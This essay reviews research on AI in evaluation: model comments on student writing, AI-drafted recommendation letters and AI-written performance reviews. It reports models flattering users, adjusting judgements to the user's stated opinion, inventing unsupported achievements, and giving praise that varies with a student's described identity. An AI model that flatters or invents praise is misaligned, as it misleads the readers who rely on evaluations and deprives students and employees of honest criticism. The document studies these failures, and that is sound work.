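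Models can also criticize student work more often than human markers do. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (Wang, Makarova and colleagues, 2025) compared three models with human markers on 141 literature reviews by graduate students writing in their second language. Markers had to score each review on nine criteria but could choose whether to comment. The models commented every time, and every comment identified a problem. Two of the three main human markers commented on most criteria but identified a problem in only 56% and 63% of their comments. The third commented 24% of the time, nearly always to point out a fault.

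Students can learn from these human habits. If a marker who usually points out faults says nothing about an essay's structure, the structure is probably fine. A model that always finds a fault gives no such clue, because strong and weak writers both get a list of things to fix. The length of the list still gives some information, since GPT-4o identified more problems when it gave lower scores, and the relationship was about as strong as for two of the human markers. But the length also depends on how the user asks. The models identified about two problems per comment when Wang and colleagues asked about all nine criteria at once, and an average of between six and eight when they asked about each criterion separately.

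The faults that models find are often real. Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026), in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, studied whether models could tell which aspects of a learner's writing were better or worse than the rest. They used 140 essays scored on ten qualities, such as accuracy and logic, and took the combined judgement of 12 consistent raters as the standard. On several qualities, the models were better than a single human rater at identifying a learner's relative weaknesses, but human raters were better at identifying relative strengths. The study used scores rather than written comments, but if the result carries over to comments, a student should take a model's criticism more seriously than its praise.

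### Feedback to medical students

Several studies in medical education have compared AI comments with teachers' comments, but they mostly measure whether the comments are useful. In *AI-Generated Versus Human Supervisor Feedback on Medical Students’ Clinical Clerkship Logs*, Kondo, Donkers and colleagues (2026) collected 161 weekly logs from students working in Japanese hospitals, along with their supervisors' comments. GPT-4o commented on the same logs, and ten doctors and ten students rated both sets of comments without knowing which was which.

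GPT-4o's comments were almost four times as long as the supervisors'. On a five-point scale for giving clear directions for improvement, GPT-4o's comments averaged 4.36 and the supervisors' averaged 2.98. For supportive tone, the averages were 4.56 and 4.33, and the difference was not significant once Kondo and colleagues allowed for differences between raters. GPT-4o's prompt contained the rating criteria, including supportive tone, which the supervisors had never seen. Even with that advantage, its comments were rated only slightly more supportive than those of busy doctors writing as they normally would. The raters also guessed the source correctly every time, so their opinions of AI could have influenced the ratings.

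GPT-4o could comment only on what the student had written, so it had no way to check whether a well-written log described good work. One rater complained that it seemed to treat days without an entry as days without practice. Supervisors could mention what they had seen on the ward, such as a student working calmly, and that kind of praise gives a reader new information about the student.

*Quality of Narrative Feedback Generated by a Large Language Model* (Fruitman, Severin and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller test, in which four students worked through five simulated neurology cases. GPT-4o and the human experts both had a list of the points each student should have covered. In feedback on how the students questioned and examined the patient, GPT-4o addressed those points every time, and the experts did so 65% of the time. Other neurologists rated GPT-4o's feedback on that part slightly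 higher than the experts', but their ratings of the feedback on the diagnosis and treatment plan did not differ significantly. Neither this study nor the Japanese one tested whether the students deserved the praise they got, so a model could do well in both and still overpraise students.

### Praise that varies with the student's identity

A short description of the student can change a model's comments on the same essay. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked four models to comment on 600 essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. They then repeated the request with one added sentence about the student, such as "The student is female", and compared the vocabulary of the comments.

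The models gave more praise and less substantive criticism when the added sentence described the student as Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or having a learning disability. The word "love" was more common in comments to girls, and "powerful" was distinctive of comments to Black students. White and male students got more remarks about evidence and argument. Students described as low achievers got less praise and more corrections of spelling and grammar than those described as high achievers, so low expectations alone don't explain the softer feedback.

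The word counts show that the emphasis changed, but not how many compliments each student got or whether the essay deserved them. The study also didn't compare the models with teachers. Tan and colleagues cite earlier research in which teachers, especially white teachers, overpraised minority students and held back criticism for fear of seeming racist, so the models may have learned the habit from human writing. Even if the mark is fair, getting compliments instead of criticism can harm students by leaving them less to work with when they revise.

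Marks show less sign of stereotyping when the model has no description of the student. In Burleigh and colleagues' test, GPT-4o's average scores for each demographic group were close to the human averages for the same group. In Tan and colleagues' study, names alone also had smaller and less consistent effects on comments than descriptions did. A teacher who pastes in an essay with the student's name on it is therefore less likely to get stereotyped praise than one who describes the student, hoping for more personal feedback.

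## Recommendation letters

How much an admissions committee can learn from an AI-drafted recommendation letter depends largely on how much the writer tells the AI about the applicant, and a busy professor may type very little.

### From a CV to finished prose

Some medical faculty in the AAMC's article give the model their job title, the student's accomplishments from the CV and personal statement, and their own observations of the student, then have it write the first draft. Ronald Rodriguez, the Texas urologist, gets an organised draft from his notes in about 30 seconds. He then asks for several rounds of revisions and edits the final version himself.

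His example notes mention a six-month project, a strong work ethic, insights that few people at the student's level would have had, and a degree of independence he seldom sees in students. The last two remarks compare the student with others, so the draft can too.

A CV contains no such comparison. If a CV lists a conference poster on knee surgery and the professor adds nothing, the model can safely write that the student presented a poster. But recommendation letters usually describe how well someone did something, so the model has to either leave that out or make up a sentence like "presented her findings with clarity and confidence", which would fit almost any student. Dana Dunleavy, who directs admissions research at the AAMC, advises letter writers to include what they have observed themselves, so that the letter is more than a summary of the student's résumé.

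### How many letter writers use AI

By early 2024, about a third of American high-school teachers had used AI to help with recommendation letters, as Klein (2024) reported in *Teachers Use This High Tech Hack to Knock Out Recommendation Letters*. The figure comes from foundry10, an education research organisation. According to Thacker (2026) in a company blog post, *31% of Teachers Used ChatGPT for College Rec Letters*, foundry10 surveyed 425 teachers in February and March 2024, and 31% had used AI for at least one letter. According to Government Technology, about half of the users wanted to make the task less stressful, and about a third thought AI improved their letters. About half of the teachers who avoided AI worried that their letters would lack a personal touch.

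The share of teachers using AI for letters is probably higher now. *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms* (Langreo, 2026) reports that the proportion using AI for any part of their work rose from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. (The 32% is barely higher than foundry10's figure for letters alone, so the two surveys probably reached different kinds of teacher.) School counsellors may have even more reason to use AI. EdSurge's *Are High School Counselors Encouraging AI for College Applications?* (2025) quotes one in West Virginia who writes 120 to 150 letters a year and uses AI when he is short of time or stuck.

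Figures for universities are scarcer. Farkhondehpour and Begur, in *Hospitalist Perceptions and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence in Writing Letters of Recommendation*, surveyed 47 doctors who teach at one academic hospital. In the previous two years, 36% had used AI for a letter, mainly to edit a draft, suggest a structure or write part of the text. Surveys of general AI use are a poor guide to its use in letters. Angehr, Bloem and colleagues (2026), in *College Faculty Perceptions of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education*, surveyed more than 3,000 American faculty members in 2025. They found that 77% used AI somewhere in their work, but only 38% used it for the most common purpose, preparing teaching materials.

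Researchers can also look for AI text in the letters themselves. Hawthorne, Tamburini and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Artificial Intelligence Usage in Orthopaedic Surgery Residency Applications*, ran letters for applicants interviewed by the University of Connecticut through a commercial detector. It flagged 5.6% of the letters from 2022–23, 5.0% the next year and 17.6% in 2024–25. But they counted a letter as AI-influenced if the detector gave less than 100% certainty that a person had written it. By the same standard, 65% of applicants' personal statements from 2022–23 counted as AI-influenced, although ChatGPT came out only partway through that year's applications. Most of the early flags on letters were therefore probably false alarms too. If the detector wrongly flags 5.6% of human letters and catches every AI one, about 13% of the 2024–25 letters had AI help.

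### The West Virginia study

The most direct evidence that AI letters hide differences between candidates comes from the family medicine department at West Virginia University. Snedegar and colleagues randomly picked seven of the applicants the department had invited to interview in 2023–24, and took two human-written letters from each application. They had ChatGPT 3.5 write a third letter for each applicant. The prompt told it to act as a physician recommending a fourth-year medical student for family medicine, and included the qualifications the applicant had highlighted in their personal statement.

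Ten faculty members who had experience of interviewing applicants agreed to rate the 21 letters from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), and eight finished. None of them knew that AI had written any of the letters. Snedegar and colleagues divided the applicants into a stronger and a weaker group, using scores that the department had given them before the interviews. These are the average ratings:

| Applicants | Traditional letters | AI letters | Difference |
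|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger group | 3.63 | 4.13 | +0.50 |
| Weaker group | 2.85 | 4.17 | +1.32 |
| All seven | 3.29 | 4.14 | +0.85 |

The two groups differed by 0.78 points in the ratings of the traditional letters and not at all in the ratings of the AI letters. If these were ratings of the applicants, they would show both inflation and almost total compression.

But the faculty were told to judge the letter and not the candidate. They were asked "How would you rate the quality of this letter of recommendation?", and Snedegar and colleagues left them to decide what "quality" meant. A clear, well-organised letter about a mediocre student deserves a high rating, and Snedegar told the AAMC that the AI letters "flowed better" and looked more professional. Saudek, Treat and colleagues (2020), in *A novel faculty development tool for writing a letter of recommendation*, avoided this problem with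 human letters by asking readers separately about the quality of the letter and their impression of the candidate. Without ratings of the candidates, we can't tell whether the AI letters would have made the West Virginia faculty think better of the weaker applicants.

Surprisingly, then, the traditional letters separated the groups. People may write more careful letters for students they admire, or stronger students may know better letter writers. The readers may also have failed to ignore the candidate. In each case, the quality of a human letter was a clue to the quality of the applicant, and ChatGPT removed that clue by writing equally well about everyone.

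ChatGPT also had no way to tell which applicants were weaker, because it had only what they had chosen to highlight about themselves, whereas the human writers could draw on their own experience of the student. (The AAMC's article describes the AI letters as rewritten versions of the human ones, but according to the paper, ChatGPT never had the human letters.) The result therefore applies best to letters that a writer generates from a student's own account of themselves, and is weaker evidence about letters like Rodriguez's, where the writer supplies comparisons with other students.

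The study is also very small. The averages imply that there were four applicants in the stronger group and three in the weaker one, so a single applicant could change the result a great deal. If readers had rated the human letters for one of the three weaker applicants a point higher, the gap between the groups would have fallen from 0.78 to 0.45. Snedegar and colleagues report that chance would produce some of their differences less than once in 10,000 times, but they appear to have counted all eight ratings of a letter as separate evidence. That is a reasonable way to show that these readers preferred these letters, but it is much weaker evidence about AI letters in general, because ChatGPT wrote only seven. Snedegar and colleagues also did not report a test of whether the gap between the groups was really smaller for AI letters.

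The way Snedegar and colleagues grouped the applicants may also have favoured the traditional letters. They used scores, and each training programme chooses what counts toward them. If West Virginia's scores included recommendation letters, the traditional letters had already influenced which group each applicant was in. All seven applicants had also done well enough to get an interview, so the study didn't include the candidates whom an inflated letter would help most.

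Snedegar and colleagues reasonably call their work a pilot study. It shows that experienced readers can prefer a letter written without first-hand knowledge of a student to letters by people who had worked with the student. It also gives good reason to suspect that letters written without such knowledge hide differences between candidates, but it cannot show how much.

### Other readers, other preferences

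Readers in another small study preferred human letters. For *Should my recommendation letter be written by artificial intelligence?*, Mansour, Burman and colleagues (2024) made an AI version of each letter that three staff members had written for 13 applicants to orthopaedic training. Three directors of orthopaedic programmes then compared the two versions without knowing which was which. They preferred the AI version for four, five and five of the 13 applicants. Mansour and colleagues report that the preference for human letters was statistically significant. But the directors preferred the human version in 25 of the 39 comparisons, and if they had no real preference, a split at least that uneven would happen about one time in ten.

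The directors varied much more in how well they recognised AI letters, identifying 15%, 92% and 77% of them. Suspicion of AI does not seem to explain their preferences, because the director who recognised only two of the 13 AI letters chose the human version most often.

In an earlier experiment, doctors rated AI and human letters about equally for quality and persuasiveness. Dolan (2023), in *ChatGPT-created letters of recommendation are nearly indistinguishable from human-authored letters, study finds*, describes how Carl Preiksaitis of Stanford University and his colleagues invented four candidates for promotion and produced 16 letters about them. Two experienced members of the team wrote half of the letters, and two junior members who had never written such letters produced the rest with ChatGPT. The 32 doctors, mostly full professors, each read eight letters and identified the source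 correctly 59.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

Novices with ChatGPT matched experienced writers, which supports the optimists' claim that AI makes a letter depend less on the writer's skill. However, the readers rated the letters they believed a person had written more highly. Their guesses were often wrong, so committees that mark down suspected AI letters would penalise some candidates whose professors had written every word.

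The West Virginia, orthopaedic and Stanford experiments reached three different results on which letters readers prefer. The AI letters came from different material in each, and a handful of readers can easily be unrepresentative. *Optimizing the Evaluation of Letters of Recommendation* (Morales-Ramirez, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) notes that people who read the same human letter often disagree about it. None of the three experiments tested whether readers of AI letters could still pick out the better candidates.

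### Praise with nothing behind it

ChatGPT has made up achievements for recommendation letters when given almost no information. In *What's in a Name?* (2024), Kaplan, Palitsky and colleagues had it write 1,400 letters from requests of 11 to 17 words. One request was only for a letter recommending Nicholas for an early career award. ChatGPT wrote that Nicholas's expertise had led to "groundbreaking discoveries". The same request with the name Abigail produced a letter about her humility and willingness to help others. Neither person existed, and the requests mentioned no discoveries or personal qualities.

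Kaplan and colleagues had planned to compare the emotional tone of the letters they generated with the 2023 version of ChatGPT, but could not because nearly all of them had the same, extremely positive score. In October 2025, Mao, Glenn and colleagues had ChatGPT-5 write letters for invented applicants to orthopaedic training. These letters averaged about 97 on a scale of positive tone from 1 to 99 (*Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, 2026).

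These results do not show that ChatGPT writes warmer letters than a typical professor, because neither team scored human letters for comparison, and those are overwhelmingly positive too. Kaplan and colleagues' requests also mentioned no weaknesses, and most asked for a letter supporting an award, so a lukewarm letter would have been inappropriate. But if nearly every letter has the same tone, readers can't use tone to tell candidates apart.

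Models may also write more elaborately about candidates who are weaker matches for a job. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026), eleven models wrote cover letters. Every model's letters scored close to the maximum on a measure of positive sentiment. Almost every model used more complicated language for moderately good matches than for very good ones, as if to make up for the poorer match. The pattern may differ in recommendation letters, since applicants use cover letters to sell themselves, but no one seems to have looked for it there.

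A professor would notice an invented prize in an AI draft, but might well leave in a sentence about the student's exceptional work ethic, because it sounds plausible and nobody can check it. Researchers have not measured how often letter writers delete sentences like this. The generated letters in these studies are first drafts, and people who use AI say they edit such drafts.

### Gender and race

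The qualities a model invents can depend on the candidate's name. *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (2023) reports significant gender bias in letters by ChatGPT and Alpaca, another early model. The researchers tested both bare descriptions of a candidate and fuller biographies, and treated made-up detail as a separate possible source of bias.

Kaplan and colleagues used 100 popular men's names and 100 popular women's names in six requests, then counted the types of words in the letters. For five of the six requests, the women's letters contained more references to other people, such as "friend" and "family". For four, they contained more words about warmth and cooperation, or more words discouraged in guides to fair letter writing, such as "hardworking" and "helpful".

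Women's letters contained fewer words about leadership and ability, such as "leader" and "excel", than men's when the request was for an "early career award" or a "kind colleague award", but more when Kaplan and colleagues used longer descriptions of similar awards. If a few extra words in the request can reverse the bias, a letter writer can't correct for it with a simple rule such as adding more leadership words for women.

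*White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (2024) tested three models and found larger gender differences of this kind in their text than in human-written biographies and reviews of professors. The evidence for reference letters is much weaker. The researchers could not find a large public collection of human letters, so they compared the models' letters with other letters that models had written from detailed biographies.

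Letters from a newer model, ChatGPT-5, differed little by gender. Mao and colleagues wrote 30 pairs of requests that were identical except that the applicant was either Hannah or Eric. The two sets of letters were about equally long and had almost the same proportions of words about leadership and about warmth. Of the 30 measures that were not simply counts of male and female words, three differed significantly, and chance alone would produce one or two. Hannah's letters had more pronouns, more words about communication, and more auxiliary verbs such as "can". When Mao and colleagues called every applicant Alex and changed only the pronouns, those three differences disappeared, but the women's letters had more words about helping and getting on with others.

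ChatGPT-5 may be less biased than its predecessor, but the requests also differed. Mao and colleagues told the model how the writer knew the applicant, so it had less to invent than if the request had contained only a name and an award. Thirty pairs of letters are also too few to reveal small differences reliably.

There is less evidence on race. *Gender and Racial Bias in AI-Generated Letters of Recommendation*, a conference paper, describes letters that ChatGPT wrote for fictional students. The content of the letters varied with details as small as the student's surname, though the requests were otherwise identical.

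Letters written without AI can also carry gender bias. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) reports that after researchers removed names and explicitly gendered words from real letters, software could still identify the candidate's gender with up to 68% accuracy. But the size of the bias seems to vary by field. Mao and colleagues cite a review that found no significant bias against women in letters for orthopaedic training, so a biased model could make letters in that field less fair than they are now.

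Most of these differences are in the type of praise rather than the amount. Letters that describe one candidate as brilliant and another as kind may be equally positive, but a committee choosing a researcher will probably prefer the brilliant candidate.

### AI letters and admission decisions

No published study appears to have tested whether AI help with a letter changes a candidate's chance of admission, or whether AI-drafted letters predict later performance worse than human ones. As of May 2026, Thacker knew of no research on the admission question. The answers could matter a good deal in American medicine, where 67.6% of residency programme directors expect letters to become more important, according to *Mentorship in a changing dermatology landscape*.

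Some of the necessary data already exist. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, analysed 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. Each application included several essays and three recommendation letters, or about 22,000 letters in total, but they searched only the essays for AI text. In 2025, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay probably written mostly by AI. In the two previous years, applicants' chance of admission was about 1.5 percentage points lower for each AI-written essay they submitted, compared with similar applicants. Admissions officers also gave lower ratings to essays they suspected were AI-written.

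Readers may judge AI use in letters differently from AI use in essays. The programme had forbidden applicants to use AI in their essays, but applicants can't control how a professor writes a letter, so a fair-minded committee might ignore signs of AI in it. Thacker suggests that a reader might instead decide the professor put little effort into the letter, and infer that the student hadn't made much of an impression.

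Researchers could use the same files to test whether AI inflates letters. Each writer also filled in a cover sheet that rated the applicant on several qualities and described the comparison group. If AI makes the prose warmer but the writer still chooses the ratings, AI-drafted letters should be more enthusiastic than human-written letters with the same ratings. If AI compresses the differences between candidates, AI-drafted letters for high- and low-rated applicants should read more alike than human-written ones. Researchers could then check which letters best predicted grades in the programme, though only for admitted applicants.

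## Performance reviews at work

A recommendation letter usually has one author, but a performance review combines the employee's self-assessment, colleagues' comments and the manager's own text. At a typical large company, the manager also proposes a rating, often on a five-point scale. Finally, managers from different teams meet to compare their ratings and change some of them, so that a 4 means the same in every team.

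### AI at each step

Employees can use AI before their manager writes anything. Cara Brennan Allamano of Lattice told SHRM that employees use it to turn bare lists of achievements into detailed drafts that make "a more compelling case" for their work. In Axios' *Managers, employees turn to ChatGPT to write performance reviews*, a former Dropbox manager says she used ChatGPT to review her staff and her peers. She also used it for her self-assessments, particularly when her manager was busy and she was only claiming to meet expectations.

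Stephen Lytle, who works in human resources at Evara Health, told Axios that he pastes his meeting notes, the employee's self-assessment and other people's feedback into ChatGPT and asks it to turn them into an evaluation.

The self-assessment and the manager's review may therefore both be AI drafts from the same notes. Suppose an employee writes "helped with the client migration", and ChatGPT turns this into "played a key role in a successful client migration". The manager, who did not follow the project closely, pastes the self-assessment into their own AI tool, and the resulting review repeats the claim. Managers from other teams then see two documents that agree, but the second adds no evidence because both are based on the same remark by the employee.

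Some software goes further and rates employees. Rippling, a payroll company, sells a system that analyses new employees' first 90 days of work, such as their code or their answers to customers. It labels each person "high potential", "typical" or "pay attention", and the manager can agree or disagree with a thumbs up or down.

AI may also affect the final meeting, where managers discuss people they have never worked with and may have only the written review to judge by. Dellarocas (2026), in *Gen AI Could Fix Performance Reviews—or Make Them Even Worse*, argues that AI drafts converge on one fluent, confident tone. Readers used to be able to tell from a vague or clumsy review that the manager had not seen much of the employee's work, and a polished draft hides this. He offers no data, but the West Virginia letters suggest he could be right, since ChatGPT wrote equally well about strong and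 weak applicants.

### Who uses it

Several large employers now supply AI tools for writing reviews. JPMorgan Chase lets managers write reviews with an internal chatbot but forbids them to use AI to assign scores or decide pay and promotions, according to a Bloomberg article that Carrier Management (2025) republished. IBM also has an in-house tool, according to Raconteur, which reports a claim by Boston Consulting Group that AI can cut the time spent writing reviews by up to 40%.

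Citi has gone further than JPMorgan. Patricia Gould, who runs pay and benefits at the bank, told HR Dive that employees with access to its AI tools could use them for self-assessments from June 2025. In October, the bank launched Citi Performance Assist, which gathers information about an employee from the bank's systems and drafts the manager's review. Managers remain responsible for the final version. Employees can opt out, but fewer than 1% have, which Gould takes as a sign that they are comfortable with the tool. They may also be reluctant to refuse their manager a time-saving tool just before the manager rates them.

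Surveys give very different figures for how many managers use AI to write feedback or reviews, and companies with something to sell paid for most of them. In the most recent, Headway surveyed 1,000 managers and found that 33% had used AI to write feedback or prepare a performance review, according to TechRadar's *How would you feel if AI wrote your performance review?* (October 2026). TechRadar describes this as a fall from 41% in a similar survey a year earlier. The 41% seems to come from ZeroBounce, an email-verification company, which asked only 250 managers and worded the question differently, so the two figures do not show a trend.

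Resume Builder's *Half of Managers Use AI To Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired* reports a higher figure. The company, which runs a website for job seekers, had the polling firm Pollfish survey 1,342 American managers in June 2025. About six in ten used AI to make decisions about their staff, and 91% of those used it to assess performance, or more than half of all the managers. But assessing performance covers more than writing reviews. The managers who used AI also said yes to nearly every use listed, including training materials (97%) and development plans (94%), so some may have agreed without much thought.

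Much of the use of AI in performance reviews is probably unofficial. In December 2025, SHRM surveyed 1,908 human resources professionals for its *State of AI in HR Full Report*. Performance management was not among the four most common uses of AI in their departments, and the fourth most common use was at only 14%. CIO Dive reported that 44% of 399 managers surveyed by The Predictive Index, which sells staff assessments to employers, had put employees' names and performance details into public AI tools. Only 45% of the organisations in that survey had a written policy on AI in performance management.

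### No direct test of inflation

No published study appears to have compared AI-drafted and human-drafted reviews of the same employees on tone, detail or ratings, so it is unknown whether AI makes performance reviews more generous. The Bloomberg article warns that an AI-assisted review may be too positive because chatbots are sycophantic, but this is only a prediction.

*ChatGPT writes performance feedback* (2023), an early test by Textio, which sells software for writing feedback, looked at gender bias rather than inflation. Textio gave ChatGPT short requests that differed only in a pronoun, such as a request to review an engineer who collaborates well with "his", "her" or "their" teammates. For more than 80% of the 150 prompts, the text was substantially the same whatever the pronoun. But feedback for women was about 15% longer, and the extra words were mostly critical. For example, feedback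 about a male engineer who "stops at nothing" to hit his goals was entirely positive, while the version for a woman included criticism. Textio says that contrasts this sharp were uncommon.

Textio gives no statistical test, and the 2023 version of ChatGPT is long out of date. The bias was also the opposite of the one Tan and colleagues found in comments on school essays, where girls got more praise and less criticism. Both results may be right, since the requests were very different, but neither is a reliable guide to how a current model would review a real employee.

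Textio also found that the feedback was full of clichés and contained no examples, which probably matters more for inflation than its other finding. The feedback was this generic because the requests contained no facts about the employee's work. A manager who types one flattering phrase will get several paragraphs of unsupported praise, much like the letters that ChatGPT wrote from a name and an award.

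*Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026) found that models write mostly formal and empathetic workplace emails, while people's vary much more and are sometimes curt or dismissive. When a model rewrote the human emails, they became more like its own. If the same happens to reviews, a blunt manager's draft will become gentler even if the manager only asks for better prose. The facts might survive, but a reader who knows the manager would lose a clue to how serious the criticism was.

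Other experiments test how employees react to AI feedback. In *Source matters, AI anxiety less so*, 192 people read the same excerpt from an imaginary review, and only the description of its author varied. Because everyone read the same text, the experiment cannot show whether AI changes what reviews contain. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at Wharton, thinks AI could make praise less believable, because an employee who reads that they did a good job may wonder, "Does the boss really think that?"

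### When the model gives the rating

The closest evidence on inflation comes from *When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026), in which GPT-5-mini gave ratings without writing any text. It first rated the chief executives of S&P 500 companies on their 2024 performance. On a scale from 1 ("unsatisfactory") to 5 ("outstanding"), about 60% got a 3, and almost nobody got a 1 or a 2.

That alone does not prove inflation, because nearly all of these executives might have met expectations. So Rilke and Sliwka also told the model to give a 5 to the best fifth of the group, a 4 to the next fifth, and so on. An accurate rater would average exactly 3. GPT-5-mini averaged 3.57, and gave 0.2% of the executives a 1 and 3.4% a 2. A lack of information about the executives could explain ratings bunched around 3, but not an average so far above it.

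In their second test, the model rated job applications that another copy of it had written to five levels of quality. When it rated them one at a time with the verbal scale, its ratings roughly followed this line:

rating = 1.5 + 0.73 × quality

The worst applications, written to have a quality of 1, scored about 2.3, the middle ones about 3.7 and the best ones 5. Scores were inflated most for weak applications and not at all for the best, as Sharma and colleagues also found in AI-assisted peer reviews. The quality levels depend on the model's ability to write a bad application on request, so some of the supposedly terrible ones may have deserved a 2.

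Rating five applications together reduced the inflation. With the scale based on fifths, the model then put about 20% of the applications at each level. The same change did not help with the chief executives, whose average rating rose slightly. Rilke and Sliwka suggest that the model learned its leniency from human writing about performance, which is mostly positive, but they did not test this.

Their third test gave the model real performance data. In an earlier experiment, online workers had typed out the text in 100 hard-to-read images, ten to a page, and got 42.5% right on average. Human raters saw a worker's result on one page and estimated the worker's overall percentage. Raters who knew that the worker's bonus would depend on their rating gave ratings 9.7 points higher for the same result than the other raters did, a difference worth about 19 cents to the worker.

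GPT-5-mini got the same information, and the bonus did not change its ratings. It rated a worker who got three of ten images right at about 36, and one who got eight right at about 62. Both ratings are roughly halfway between the worker's result and the average, which is close to the best possible estimate from a single page. The ratings were compressed because the evidence was limited, but they were not inflated, and they were much more accurate than the human ratings.

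A model can therefore be less lenient than people when it has a clear measure of performance and nobody is asking it to be kind. Few office jobs have such a measure. A product manager's year of work is more like a chief executive's than like a page of typed words, and the model was lenient with chief executives. In a real review, the manager also chooses what to tell the model and what to do with its answer.

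### Managers who prefer good news

An accurate tool can still lead to inflated reviews if managers use its high ratings and ignore its low ones. UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment by Fangbin Lin, Mandy Cheng and Kerry Humphreys with 242 experienced managers. Each evaluated an imaginary employee and could use an algorithm's rating of the employee's relationships with customers. About 60% used the rating when it was high, compared with 42% when it was low. Reluctance to use the low rating was linked to fear of harming the relationship with the employee.

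Letting managers adjust the final score did not make them more willing to use a low rating. But when they could change how much weight the algorithm gave to different kinds of customer feedback, 63% used it. The researchers think this helped managers understand how the algorithm reached its result.

The algorithm produced only a score and no text, so the percentages may not apply to language models. But a manager who dislikes a chatbot's harsh draft can avoid it even more easily, by asking for a kinder one.

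### Working with the person afterwards

Unlike most letter writers, managers have to keep working with the people they evaluate, which made them lenient long before AI. AI could make them more lenient by offering pleasant wording that avoids an argument. It could also make them franker, if they held back because criticism was hard to put into words. Managers use AI for more than praise. In Headway's survey, 27% of managers had used it to help with uncomfortable conversations. In Resume Builder's survey, 88% of the managers who used AI to manage people had used it to draft performance improvement plans, which set out what an employee must do better.

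### Praise that costs nothing

Companies commonly set a fixed budget for raises and bonuses, and some also tell managers what share of their staff should get each rating. A manager with ten employees might have only two top ratings to give, so the third-best employee gets a 3 or a 4 out of 5 even if the manager thinks they deserve a 5. These limits don't apply to the written review, so the manager can soften the disappointment with praise that would fit a 5, and AI makes such a review quick to write.

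If a company strictly caps high ratings, the average rating cannot rise, so inflation would appear only in the wording of reviews. To find it, researchers would have to compare the wording of AI-drafted and human-drafted reviews with the same rating. However, UNSW BusinessThink reports that 60% to 70% of employees typically get one of the top two ratings, so many companies must have loose caps or none.

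Warm wording with an average rating can leave an employee unsure why the raise was so small. It can also do harm later, when someone else reads the file. Humphreys points out that employees can get by under a supportive manager until a new one judges their work differently.

### Inflated reviews in court

Praise in a performance review can become evidence against the employer that wrote it. In American discrimination cases, an employer typically has to give a legitimate reason for a dismissal, and the employee can then try to show that the reason is a pretext. If the stated reason is poor performance, a recent glowing review helps the employee's case. The review is not conclusive, because performance can decline and courts often focus on whether the employer honestly believed its reason at the time.

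Even a draft that isn't glowing can cause this problem. Suppose a manager's notes say "missed three deadlines, two clients complained", and the AI draft says the employee "continues to build her time-management and communication skills". If the company dismisses her six months later for missing deadlines, her lawyer can point out that her review never mentioned missed deadlines. The notes might help the company, if the manager kept them, but they would also show that the manager knew about the missed deadlines and signed a review that left them out.

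## Whether the praise comes from the model, the request or the writer

Models flatter their users, but an evaluation usually praises someone else. When a professor asks for a letter about a student, any praise is for the student, and models seem quite willing to criticise people who are not the user.

Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* with 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Seven models saw each post twice, once with a request to comment on the narrator's actions and once as the user's own message. In one post, a juror recognised the defendant as an unpleasant acquaintance from college, told nobody, and pushed the jury during deliberations. One model called this highly unethical and possibly illegal when the juror was the narrator, but when the juror was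 the user, it said that disclosing the connection might have been beneficial.

Each model dropped between 28% and 46% of its verdicts against the narrator when the narrator was the user, and rarely changed a verdict in the other direction. Only the version that presented the narrator as someone else explicitly asked for a judgement, so the wording may explain part of the difference. Even so, the models judged strangers harshly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the narrator in the wrong in 94% of the posts, and Qwen 2.5, the most lenient model, did so in 58%. A student is also a stranger to the model, so a glowing letter needs some further explanation.

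### Five explanations

There are at least five, and more than one may be true:

1. The model gives the writer what the writer seems to want. People who ask for a recommendation letter usually hope that the candidate will succeed.
2. Preference training has made warm text more likely in general, whoever it describes.
3. The model imitates human letters, which were inflated long before AI.
4. The notes are too thin for a full page, and the model fills the gaps with favourable generalities.
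5. The model judges the work reasonably well but doesn't know the local scale, such as how rare an 8 is at a particular conference.

Each explanation predicts that a different change would reduce the extra praise:

| Source of the extra praise | What should reduce it | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| The writer's wish | The writer mentions doubts about the candidate | Examples of past ratings |
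| General warmth | A version of the model from before preference training | A different kind of document |
| Imitation | A kind of document in which people are usually frank | A version of the model from before preference training |
| Gaps in the notes | Fuller notes, including weaknesses | Examples of past ratings |
| An unfamiliar scale | Examples of work that earned each score | Fuller notes about the same work |

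Some of these causes are hard to separate in practice. Asking for a "recommendation letter" suggests that the writer wants praise, but it also names a type of document that is usually full of it. A researcher could keep the type of document the same and vary only what the writer says about the candidate. If the letter stays glowing even when the writer expresses doubts, the writer's wish for praise can't be the main cause.

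### Following the writer's opinion

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) came close to that experiment. (The lead author is Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic, not the Sharma of the Cornell peer-review study.) The researchers asked five chatbots to comment on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems. They then repeated each request with an added sentence, such as "I really like the argument" or "I really dislike the poem", and had GPT-4 judge whether the comments had become more positive.

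The comments were often kinder when users said they liked the work and harsher when they said they disliked it. Some prompts said the user had written the work, and kindness in those cases is ordinary flattery. But a user who only likes or dislikes a poem is in much the same position as a teacher with a pupil's essay. The harsher comments suggest that the model was following the user's wishes rather than being warm in general, since general warmth should have kept the comments kind. The test counted how often the tone changed, not by how much, so it can't show how far a teacher's opinion would move a pupil's mark.

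Those chatbots are very old, but newer models can also be too agreeable. *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* tests models on mathematics, including the grading of solutions. When solving problems that the researchers had made contradictory, GPT-5.2 behaved sycophantically 36% of the time, even at a high reasoning setting. That figure doesn't cover grading. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reused the test with solutions, arguments and poems. Instructions against sycophancy appear to have made the feedback less positive on average, which would mean the tone still depends heavily on the request.

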